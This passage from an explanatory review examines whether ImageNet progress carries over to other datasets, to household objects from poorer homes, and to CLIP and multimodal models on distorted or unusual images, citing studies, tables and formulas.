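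People make similar mistakes, at least in memory. ShortCutsTV describes a 1981 experiment in which people waited in a room they believed was an office. When asked later what they had seen, almost a third remembered books, although there weren't any. The model's mistake is harder to excuse because it still has the picture when it answers, while these people were answering from memory after leaving the room.

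An Vo and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo or extra legs to animals, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. The strongest models of early 2025 averaged only about 17% correct, usually because they gave the number that was right for the original, such as four legs for a five-legged dog.

The odds rule also describes this error. Nearly every dog in a model's training data has four legs, so the odds against five are enormous, and only very strong evidence from the picture can overcome them. A person also expects four legs but can look again and count. Removing the backgrounds made the models considerably more accurate, which suggests that the surroundings had strengthened their bias towards the usual number.

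Some of these failures may have little to do with context, because the same models also made mistakes when counting ordinary things. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. But these models, from early 2025, were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet-1k contains, and they could still recognise a dog while miscounting its legs.

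## Does progress on ImageNet carry over to other categories and places?

Network designs that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on other web photographs after researchers train them on the new categories. But on several practical tasks, such as diagnosing crop diseases, the later improvements on ImageNet brought almost no gain. Image-recognition systems are also less accurate on household objects from poorer homes, and higher ImageNet scores haven't closed that gap.

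### What could carry over

A defender of the benchmark could say that its purpose was to show which methods learn well, not to produce a network that recognises everything. In 2012, results on it showed that large convolutional networks could learn to recognise objects from enough labelled pictures, and networks of this kind then improved results on many other computer vision tasks. If a method that learns ImageNet's thousand categories well also learns any other thousand well, it hardly matters that giraffes aren't on the list, because anyone who needs to recognise them can collect pictures and train a network.

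Whether this defence works depends on what carries over from ImageNet. Accuracy might carry over, so that a network that scores 80% on ImageNet also scores about 80% elsewhere, but the tests with new photographs and odd angles mostly rule this out. The ranking of networks might carry over even if their scores don't, so that the better of two networks on ImageNet is also better on other pictures. The features a network learns from ImageNet might also help it recognise other things after further training.

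### How transfer learning works

Reusing a network's features for a new task is called transfer learning. Suppose a conservation group wants to tell 20 species of antelope apart and has 50 photographs of each, which is very little for training a large network from random weights. It could instead do the following:

1. Take a network trained on ImageNet-1k and remove its last layer.
2. Add a new last layer with 20 sets of weights, one per species.
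3. Train the network on the antelope photographs, using the same penalty as before, $-\log p_y$ for each picture with the correct label *y*.

The group can keep the old features fixed and train only the new layer, or it can fine-tune the network, which means adjusting all the weights. If *V* stands for the weights of the new layer and $\theta$ for the weights that produce the features, the two options are

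$$\text{fixed features:}\;\min_{V} \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(V, \theta_{\text{ImageNet}}) \qquad \text{fine-tuning:}\;\min_{V,\,\theta} \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(V, \theta)$$

where fine-tuning starts from $\theta = \theta_{\text{ImageNet}}$. To find out how much ImageNet helped, researchers also train the same design from scratch, with random starting weights and only the new pictures.

### Do better ImageNet networks have better features?

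*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared all three kinds of training. It tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets, which included foods, birds, cars, flowers, textures and scenes.

Averaging accuracy over such different datasets is awkward, because one extra percentage point means more at 95% than at 50%. The researchers therefore averaged the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, as Xu and colleagues did for distorted pictures. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 90% to 93.1%, since both raise the odds by half.

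| Training on the new dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only a new last layer | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| From scratch | 0.55 |

The correlation for training from scratch was lower overall, but it differed by dataset size. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets and only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 pictures.

These results are good evidence that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy have more useful features, but only if the networks are otherwise trained the same way. When the researchers first used networks from public collections and kept the features fixed, they found no significant correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other datasets. They traced this to four common training settings, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but made about as much difference on the other datasets as the choice between the worst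 and the best network. Some of these settings slightly raised ImageNet accuracy while making the features much worse for other tasks.

Starting from ImageNet also helps less when the new categories are much finer. On a dataset of 196 makes and models of car, the best network got 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than that dataset, but it sorts them into only 10 categories, such as "sports car", so a network can classify its images correctly without learning to tell one sports car from another. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning still reached a good level of accuracy about 17 times faster than training from scratch.

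A network can learn new categories through transfer learning, but not as easily as people can. The datasets in this study had between 20 and 5,000 labelled training pictures per category, and someone had to choose the new categories before training began.

### The same ranking on a different thousand categories

All 16 of those designs came out of years of work on ImageNet, so another benchmark might have led to different ones. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* by building a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it.

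The researchers started from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web pictures, and listed the WordNet nouns in its captions. They removed every noun that belonged to an ImageNet category or had too few pictures. For each remaining noun, they used a language model to compare the captions with the dictionary definition and kept the pictures whose captions matched best. This produced 1,000 categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", each with 1,000 pictures whose labels nobody checked by hand.

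They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new pictures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet scored about 40% on ImageNot and the best network about 60%, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. The accuracy figures clearly didn't carry over, although the unchecked labels probably explain part of the drop. But the relative improvement was almost identical:

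$$\frac{85}{57} \approx 1.49, \qquad \frac{60}{40} = 1.50$$

Across all nine, the relative improvements on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

This is the strongest evidence for the benchmark, because it suggests that progress didn't depend on ImageNet's odd list of categories or its hand-checked labels. The researchers also limited in advance how much they could tune each network, so they couldn't keep adjusting one until it ranked where they expected. However, the nine designs are all famous successes, and their ImageNet scores span 28 points, which makes their order easier to reproduce than an order among close competitors. ImageNot's pictures also come from the web, as ImageNet's do.

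Networks still learned better features from ImageNet than from ImageNot. When the researchers kept those features fixed and trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten categories, the ImageNet networks did notably better.

### Where higher scores bring little or nothing

Kornblith and colleagues' 12 datasets also all came from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, 2023) instead chose six datasets that experts had assembled for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset, with extensive tuning, and fitted a line to the results of the networks with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

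| Task | Gain for every 10 extra points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 1.1 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

The trends look much steeper when they include older and weaker networks such as AlexNet. So the early progress on ImageNet carried over to these tasks, but most of the later progress in network design did not.

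The line is flat for the satellite images because the task is too easy to separate the networks, since every network with over 60% on ImageNet already got more than 98.5%. The line for eye disease is flat even though there was room for improvement. The winners of a public competition on that task reached 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors. Fang and colleagues got 0.896 with ResNet-50 and 0.890 with the much deeper ResNet-152, after adding more training pictures and varying them more. The improvement came from changes to the data rather than a better ImageNet design. Varying the colours and angles of the training pictures added about 0.03 by itself.

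The ranking can even reverse. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) generated 500 convolutional networks by choosing the number and width of their layers at random, and trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which (without ties) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

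where $d_i$ is the difference between a network's two ranks and *n* is the number of networks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1. The last column compares each dataset with a version of ImageNet cut down to a similar number of categories.

| Dataset | Categories | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
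| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The average was only 0.19. For power lines and natural scenes, picking a network by its ImageNet score would have been worse than picking one at random. The best networks for these two datasets had fewer layers than those for ImageNet. Matching the number of categories raised the average to 0.51, so the best design seems to depend on how many categories there are. The result for concrete means little because nearly every network had near-perfect accuracy.

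### Why the results differ

Several of the studies used CIFAR-10, so their results can be compared. Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative relationship between performance on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, while Salaudeen and Hardt found that their nine designs kept roughly the same order as on ImageNet when trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Both studies used the same pictures, so the difference must come from the networks or the training.

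One likely cause is the range of networks. The nine famous designs differ greatly in size and accuracy, whereas the 500 random ones all need about the same amount of computation. When the networks in a study are more alike, the correlation falls even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed. If the spread of ImageNet scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, and the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation of *r* becomes

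$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Cutting the spread to a quarter lowers a correlation of 0.9 to 0.46. But a narrower range can't explain negative correlations or nearly flat lines, because it doesn't systematically change the slope.

The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other datasets also depends on how networks are trained. A network fine-tuned from ImageNet features benefits from both its design and what it has already learned, while one trained from scratch benefits only from its design. Kornblith and colleagues found a weaker relationship for networks trained from scratch, and Fang and colleagues report that Tuggener and colleagues' correlations were also higher with fine-tuning.

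The choice of target data probably explains most of the disagreement between the two fine-tuning studies. Fang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with their own methods and found the same strong relationship as Kornblith and colleagues, so their procedure wasn't the cause. They suspect that what matters is whether the images come from the web. Their own results don't fit this neatly, because microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like web photographs, showed the largest gain, while ordinary photographs of cassava leaves showed almost none.

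### Household objects in different homes

In those studies, researchers retrained each network for its new task. People travelling abroad can recognise most soap and sofas without retraining, so it is also worth testing whether networks recognise familiar kinds of objects in unfamiliar homes.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's income. They tested five commercial image-recognition services and one network trained on public data. People judged whether any of a system's top five answers matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower on photographs from households with incomes below $50 a month than on those from households with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for objects photographed in Somalia or Burkina Faso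 than in the United States.

Some objects look different from one country to another. When shown soap in a home in Nepal, all six systems gave "food" as their first answer. For soap in a British home, the answers included "sink" and "soap dispenser". Objects also appear in different surroundings, as when a toothbrush is kept in a home without a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, a 2023 study of the same problem, lists the categories that differ most between poor and rich homes, including nappies, which differ in colour, shape and texture, and kitchen sinks, which differ in shape, angle and background.

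DeVries and colleagues blame the way researchers collect training pictures. ImageNet and two other popular datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Researchers also usually search using English words, and a search for "wedding" in Hindi returns very different pictures from the same search in English. ImageNet's organisers translated their queries into four languages, but three of these were European.

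Some of the gap comes from how the pictures are labelled rather than from a failure of recognition. Dollar Street labels some objects by their use, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show pots a family uses to keep things cool. The people who judged the answers were also all in the United States, which may have affected their judgements.

Higher ImageNet scores have brought much smaller gains on photos of household objects from around the world than on the usual tests. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on two collections of such photos, Dollar Street and GeoDE. A 10-point gain on ImageNet accompanied gains of about 12 points on ImageNetV2 and 14 on tests such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, but only 5 on Dollar Street.

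They also measured the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions:

$$\Delta = \max_{i,j} |P_i - P_j|$$

where $P_i$ is the accuracy in region *i*. On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. It averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 for the best CLIP model, despite its much larger training set.

The tripling is less bad than it sounds, because a very weak model does badly everywhere and so can't have a large gap. If accuracy rises from 10% to 40% in Europe and from 5% to 25% in Africa, the gap triples from 5 to 15 points, although the model has become five times as accurate in Africa. On GeoDE, accuracy in the two regions improved at similar rates. But there is no sign in either collection that better ImageNet scores were closing the gap.

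Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on Dollar Street did help:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Dollar Street (%) | 23.5 | 76.8 |
| Regional gap on Dollar Street (points) | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy on GeoDE (%) | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| Regional gap on GeoDE (points) | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Some of the large gain on Dollar Street probably came from learning that collection's labelling conventions. The results on GeoDE are more convincing because the network was not trained on GeoDE's pictures. Since the features stayed the same, they must already have contained information that distinguishes these objects, which the original last layer hadn't used well.

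### Name that dataset

If datasets were fair samples of the visual world, it would be hard to tell which one a photograph came from. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify a photograph's source among 12 datasets. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. They also trained programs to recognise objects in one dataset and tested them on another, where they did much worse. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision*, a 2022 study, credits them with the first test of this kind.

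Datasets are biased for several reasons. People who build them choose particular kinds of pictures, and photographers tend to photograph objects in similar ways. Datasets also differ in which pictures they use as examples of "not a car", which affects what a program learns about cars.

Researchers hoped that larger and more varied collections would solve the problem. Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the test with three modern collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). Their network identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They conclude that modern networks have made the test much easier and that dataset bias remains. Researchers have since applied the test in other fields, including brain imaging, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

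High accuracy at telling two datasets apart doesn't show how serious their bias is. Salaudeen and Hardt's network could tell ImageNet from ImageNot 97% of the time, but that could be partly because one contains dogs and the other contains cleats. Such a difference in subject matter is less worrying than a difference in how the same subject looks.

Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, collected new pictures for ImageNet's own categories, selecting them by caption alone. Networks trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new pictures. The researchers attribute this to the way ImageNet was built: workers looked at each picture before accepting it, which favours stereotypical examples. Selecting by caption allows more varied pictures, but a caption that mentions a canoe can also accompany a picture with no canoe in it, so wrong labels may account for some of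 the difference.

### Can one benchmark stand for general ability?

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that influential benchmarks lack construct validity when researchers treat them as measures of general progress. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but whose last door, marked "everything else", leads outside.

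By this argument, ImageNet, like any benchmark, has a finite set of categories and pictures that particular people chose for particular reasons, while general visual recognition is not limited to a fixed set. A high score is therefore evidence of how well a model recognises pictures like those in ImageNet, and a claim about recognition in general needs separate evidence.

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a benchmark can be useful without measuring general ability. They say its main purpose is to rank methods reliably, and that people who point to falling accuracy on new data are expecting it to serve a different one. A model's benchmark score doesn't tell us how accurate it will be on new data, but the model with the highest score may still be a good choice there. On the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' website, Hardt's group treats it as an open question why benchmarks still give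 reliable rankings after so much repeated use.

Both arguments can be right because they are about different claims. Accepting the reply means giving up the claim that Raji and colleagues attack, that an ImageNet score measures how well a network recognises things in general. The reply also depends on the ranking holding on the tasks people care about. The ranking held on ImageNot and many web datasets, but poorly or not at all on several practical ones.

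The reply doesn't address Russakovsky's objection either. To rank the networks on ImageNot, the researchers had to retrain every network on about a million new pictures. This shows that the methods can learn other categories, but the networks trained only on ImageNet still couldn't recognise any of them.

### Do the scores still separate the best models?

Recent evidence is sparse. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 review, concludes that models rank in largely the same order by top-1, top-5 or multi-label accuracy, but that finer comparisons depend on the measure. *LOVM* (2023) found that ranking vision-language models by ImageNet accuracy misses how their order changes between datasets. A single ranking can't show, for example, that one model is better for satellite images and another for pets.

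Higher ImageNet scores are also getting harder to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues found that people are more likely to accept the answers of more accurate networks, which suggests that the progress up to 2020 was real. But by then, people without special training accepted the best networks' answers almost as often as the official labels, so they could no longer tell whether a further gain meant better recognition or a closer fit to the peculiarities of ImageNet.

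## Do models trained on web-scale data recognise more than people?

Models trained on pictures and text from the web almost certainly have names for more kinds of things than any one person, but they recognise rare things much less reliably than common ones. The best image models now match or beat people on heavily distorted pictures when there are only 16 answers to choose from. Multimodal language models still name fewer of ImageNet's objects correctly than a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Correcting the wrong labels closes almost half of that gap for the strongest model tested.

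### How CLIP replaces the fixed list

An ordinary classifier has one set of weights for each category, so adding giraffes means collecting pictures of giraffes and training new weights. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, instead computes the weights from a written description of each category. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures and the text that appeared with them on the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pictures for each.

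CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers $u(x)$, and the text encoder turns a piece of text *t* into a list $v(t)$ of the same length. The program scales both lists to a standard size, then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Training repeats four steps:

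1. Take 32,768 pictures with their texts.
2. Calculate the similarity of every picture to every text, about a billion pairs in all.
3. For each picture, use softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities, and calculate the penalty $-\log p$ for the text that really came with it. Do the same for each text, with the pictures as the options.
4. Adjust both networks slightly to reduce the average penalty.

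To classify a picture, someone writes a caption $t_k$ for each category, such as "A photo of a giraffe", and CLIP picks the caption with the highest similarity. The probabilities are

$$p(t_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s\,u(x) \cdot v(t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u(x) \cdot v(t_j)}}$$

where *s* is a number learned in training that can be at most 100. Suppose *s* is 100 and a picture has similarities of 0.28 to the giraffe caption, 0.25 to a zebra caption and 0.20 to a horse caption. The probabilities are then about 95% for giraffe, 5% for zebra and almost nothing for horse.

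Here $v(t_k)$ replaces the weights $w_k$ in a fixed-list classifier. Anyone can add roses to the list by typing another caption. But CLIP can only choose among the captions it receives, with no option for "none of these". Radford and colleagues call this a significant restriction compared with a model that writes its own captions.

Researchers call this use of CLIP zero-shot classification, because the model hasn't trained on labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on. CLIP got 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million labelled pictures. Expanding each category name into a caption, such as "A photo of a crane" instead of "crane", added 1.3 points, and averaging 80 different wordings added another 3.5. A category name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one category for the crane that is a bird and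 another for the machine.

The term "zero-shot" can overstate how new the test tasks were. The search terms used to collect CLIP's training pictures included the entries in WordNet, and therefore the names of ImageNet's categories. Radford and colleagues also acknowledge repeatedly checking scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP, which someone with a truly new task couldn't do.

### Cat and dog breeds

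Radford and colleagues also asked five people to look at each of 3,669 pictures of cats and dogs and choose among 37 breeds or answer "I don't know". The participants did this first without examples, then with one example picture of each breed, and then with two.

| Accuracy (%) | Average person | Majority vote of five | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 53.7 | 57.0 | 93.5 |
| One example per breed | 75.7 | 80.3 | – |
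| Two examples per breed | 75.7 | 85.0 | – |

CLIP was far more accurate than people who were given only the breed names. This is mostly a difference in knowledge, since people who can't say what a Birman looks like may still see clearly how it differs from a Siamese. Seeing one picture of each breed raised their accuracy by 22 percentage points, and nearly all of the gain was on pictures they had been unsure about. A dog breeder would presumably have done much better with the names alone.

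CLIP makes much poorer use of examples than people do. The researchers kept its features fixed and trained a new last layer on a few labelled pictures per category. Averaged over 20 datasets, it took about four pictures per category to match the accuracy that CLIP reached from the names alone. With one picture per category, CLIP was less accurate than with names alone, whereas people became more accurate. A lone picture of a dog on a sofa could be an example of either, and a name rules out many such misunderstandings. People seem to combine the example with what they already know about dogs, and this method doesn't.

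The amount of training is also very different. CLIP went through its 400 million pictures 32 times, which would take 405 years at one picture per second.

The comparison is closer for everyday things. Radford and colleagues used STL-10, a dataset of small pictures from ten common categories such as cat, ship and truck, to check that their participants were paying attention. The participants got 94% right, and CLIP got 99.3%. But CLIP did badly at counting objects, classifying satellite pictures and recognising German traffic signs. The researchers say that people without special training can do these tasks reliably, but they didn't test this.

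### What made CLIP robust?

Networks trained on ImageNet-1k lose accuracy on new photographs, sketches and objects at odd angles, and almost nothing researchers tried before CLIP reduced the loss by much. Radford and colleagues compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on seven other image sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP shrank the gap between the two by up to 75%. It was more accurate on the other sets than its ImageNet score would predict, which is called high effective robustness.

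They then trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other sets, which show the same kinds of things, fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, but dropped by 4.7 points on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R and by 3.8 on ObjectNet. Most of the effective robustness disappeared. CLIP's features had not changed, so the loss came from training the last layer to use them for ImageNet.

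CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so its success doesn't show which difference matters. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. Taori and colleagues had already found that training on subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness, which made the number of pictures an unlikely cause.

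Researchers tested the effect of language by collecting the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and this text, in the same way as CLIP, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP's. Starting the first model with CLIP's trained text encoder made it more accurate but no more robust.

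They also tried the reverse, keeping varied pictures and removing most of the language. They used about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, on which CLIP's method produces robust models. They first trained a network without text by having it match altered copies of the same picture, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label.

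| Training on the Flickr pictures | ImageNet (%) | Average on shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's method, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures alone, then labels from captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The results were nearly the same, although the second network never used a language model. Fang and colleagues conclude that the range of training pictures accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

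The models in these experiments were much less accurate than CLIP, and Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) warn in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* that patterns among weak models may not hold for strong ones. They also compared models trained with CLIP's method to ordinary classifiers whose labels came from captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust on two collections of web pictures, but always less robust on the Flickr collection. So the training method can also affect robustness, and its effect depends on the pictures and their captions.

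The selection of pictures mattered at least as much. When Feuer and colleagues trained a model with CLIP's method on 2 million random Flickr pictures, it scored 11.9% on ImageNet and an average of 5.4% on four shifted test sets. With 2.2 million pictures whose captions mentioned an ImageNet category, it scored 16.7% and 10.8%. Neither study found that a model needs full sentences to become robust, though both found that the choice of pictures matters a great deal.

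### Generalisation or exposure?

If varied training pictures explain CLIP's robustness, CLIP may recognise sketches because it has seen many of them. ImageNet-Sketch tested networks trained on photographs with unfamiliar pictures, but CLIP's training pictures came from the web, which is full of drawings. Researchers disagree about how much CLIP's results reflect an ability to cope with new kinds of pictures, rather than familiarity with the kinds used in the tests.

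Copies of test images in the training set seem to explain very little of CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training set for near-duplicates of test pictures from 35 datasets. The typical dataset had an overlap of 2.2%, and the largest estimated effect on accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, for a collection of bird pictures. ObjectNet couldn't overlap because its pictures were released after CLIP's training set was collected. However, this method would not detect thousands of banana drawings in the training set if none was a near-duplicate of the one in the test.

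In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed captioned pictures from the LAION collection until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training pictures are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but were still accurate overall, so close resemblance between individual training and test pictures can't fully explain CLIP's accuracy.

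In 2024, the same group removed whole styles instead. They trained CLIP models only on natural photographs and tested them on drawings, paintings and other renditions. This time the models lost a large part of their accuracy. The two results are compatible, since a model may not need a training picture that closely matches the test picture but does seem to need plenty of pictures in a similar style.

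Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues asked a related question about categories in 2024. They counted how often some 4,000 concepts appeared in the training data of vision-language models and compared the counts with the models' accuracy. The relationship was roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where *f* is the number of training examples of a concept. Each tenfold increase in examples brings about the same gain. If that gain is 10 points, for example, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as many examples. The models did poorly on a new test made up of rare concepts.

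Many rare things are species that look much like their relatives, which could also make them harder to recognise. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend after allowing for how similar the training and test pictures were, and on artificial pictures. The same year, Xin Wen and colleagues found that CLIP still needs examples but is less affected by uneven numbers of them than ordinary classifiers are, partly because each batch of training pictures contains only some of the categories, so common ones don't always compete with rare ones.

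CLIP was 88% accurate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a very basic classifier trained on the raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar pictures in CLIP's training data. They conclude that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalisation, and mostly avoids it by training on so much data that few things are new.

It is fair for a model to see drawings in training before it is tested on them, because people have also seen drawings before they take such a test. But given that exposure, a good result on ImageNet-Sketch is strong evidence that CLIP can recognise sketches, and much weaker evidence that it could recognise objects in a style nobody has invented yet.

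### Distortions that are rare on the web

To separate the two explanations, researchers need pictures that a web-trained model is unlikely to have seen. The noise, blur and snow in ImageNet-C no longer qualify. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar pictures in LAION, so they designed six stranger distortions, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic:** small pictures of similar average colour replace the tiles of the original.
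- **Vertical lines:** short, bent line segments redraw the picture.
- **Glitched:** parts of the picture move sideways and the colours come apart.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** squares become alternately lighter and darker.
- **Geometric shapes:** up to 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes cover the picture.
- **Stickers:** up to 1,200 small patches from other pictures cover it.

They applied these to ImageNet validation images from 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and fruit, and tested 58 image models as well as the multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 students under laboratory conditions. Each student saw 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 answers. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on a category. Earlier experiments by Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for only 200 milliseconds.

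The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The "best model" column shows the highest score in each row among the 16 image models that the paper lists individually, and the best model is not the same in every row. In the last row, the column shows the score of the model with the highest overall average.

| Accuracy (%) | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
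|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The models do far better on the checkerboard and the shapes. On the mosaic, vertical lines and glitches, the best people and the best models do about equally well, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. GPT-4o was more accurate than the average person overall but less accurate on the mosaic and the glitches.

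The human scores are less precise than they look in the table. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in each row is the best of about six people, and the 55.2% combines the scores of different people. Each of those scores is based on 300 pictures, so its margin of error is five or six points. The small differences on the first three distortions could therefore be due to chance, but chance can't explain the 35-point lead on the checkerboard.

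The stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models used the background still visible to identify it. Most of the models also had an advantage, because they had trained on ImageNet, which supplied the test pictures. The scores for shapes and stickers also need some caution, because the paper's tables give different scores on them for one of the models before any special training.

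Besides the search, Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the distortions are new to the models. They compared features of LAION's pictures with features of each test set, and LAION-C was further away than ImageNet-C (about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of distance). Models were also less accurate on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence, since a distortion can be hard without being new, and the researchers had chosen distortions that challenged models in early tests. But people probably haven't posted many photographs rebuilt from bent vertical lines, so the good results suggest that these models can handle some kinds of pictures they haven't seen before.

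Networks trained only on ImageNet-1k did much worse. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%, compared with 6% for guessing and 47.0% for the average person. A version of BEiT v2, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k's pictures, averaged 47.7%. But its training targets came from CLIP's features, so it also learned indirectly from CLIP's 400 million pictures.

Li and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is how much models and people get the same pictures wrong beyond chance. The values reached about 0.4, and they concluded that accurate models still use different strategies from people. That conclusion isn't secure, because every student saw different pictures, so nobody could calculate how consistent people were with each other. On the test set from 2021, the typical value between two people was only about 0.39.

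The test allows only 16 answers, which limits what it can show about the range of categories that people or models recognise. Someone who can make out a bird-like shape in the mosaic gets full marks without knowing which bird it is, and someone who can tell only that it's an animal has a one-in-seven chance of guessing right. The test measures recognition of a few very familiar categories under very unusual conditions, so a model could do well on it without being able to recognise a giraffe.

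### Naming things without a list

Multimodal language models can answer in free text, so they don't need a list of categories. This makes them the closest match to how people name what they see, but their answers are harder to mark. If a picture of a sofa is labelled "studio couch", someone has to decide whether "sofa" is right.

Earlier studies disagreed about how good these models are. In 2024, Yuhui Zhang and colleagues found them far behind CLIP, while Huan Liu and colleagues found newer ones close to CLIP or ahead of it. In their 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues show that the method of testing explains much of the disagreement. They gave five multimodal language models the same ImageNet pictures in three ways:

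- **Free naming:** the model names the object in its own words. A program then finds the closest of the 1,000 category names, by comparing the text in the way that CLIP compares captions with pictures.
- **Multiple choice:** the model picks one of four names.
- **Full list:** the model receives all 1,000 names and picks one. If it answers with something else, a program again finds the closest name.

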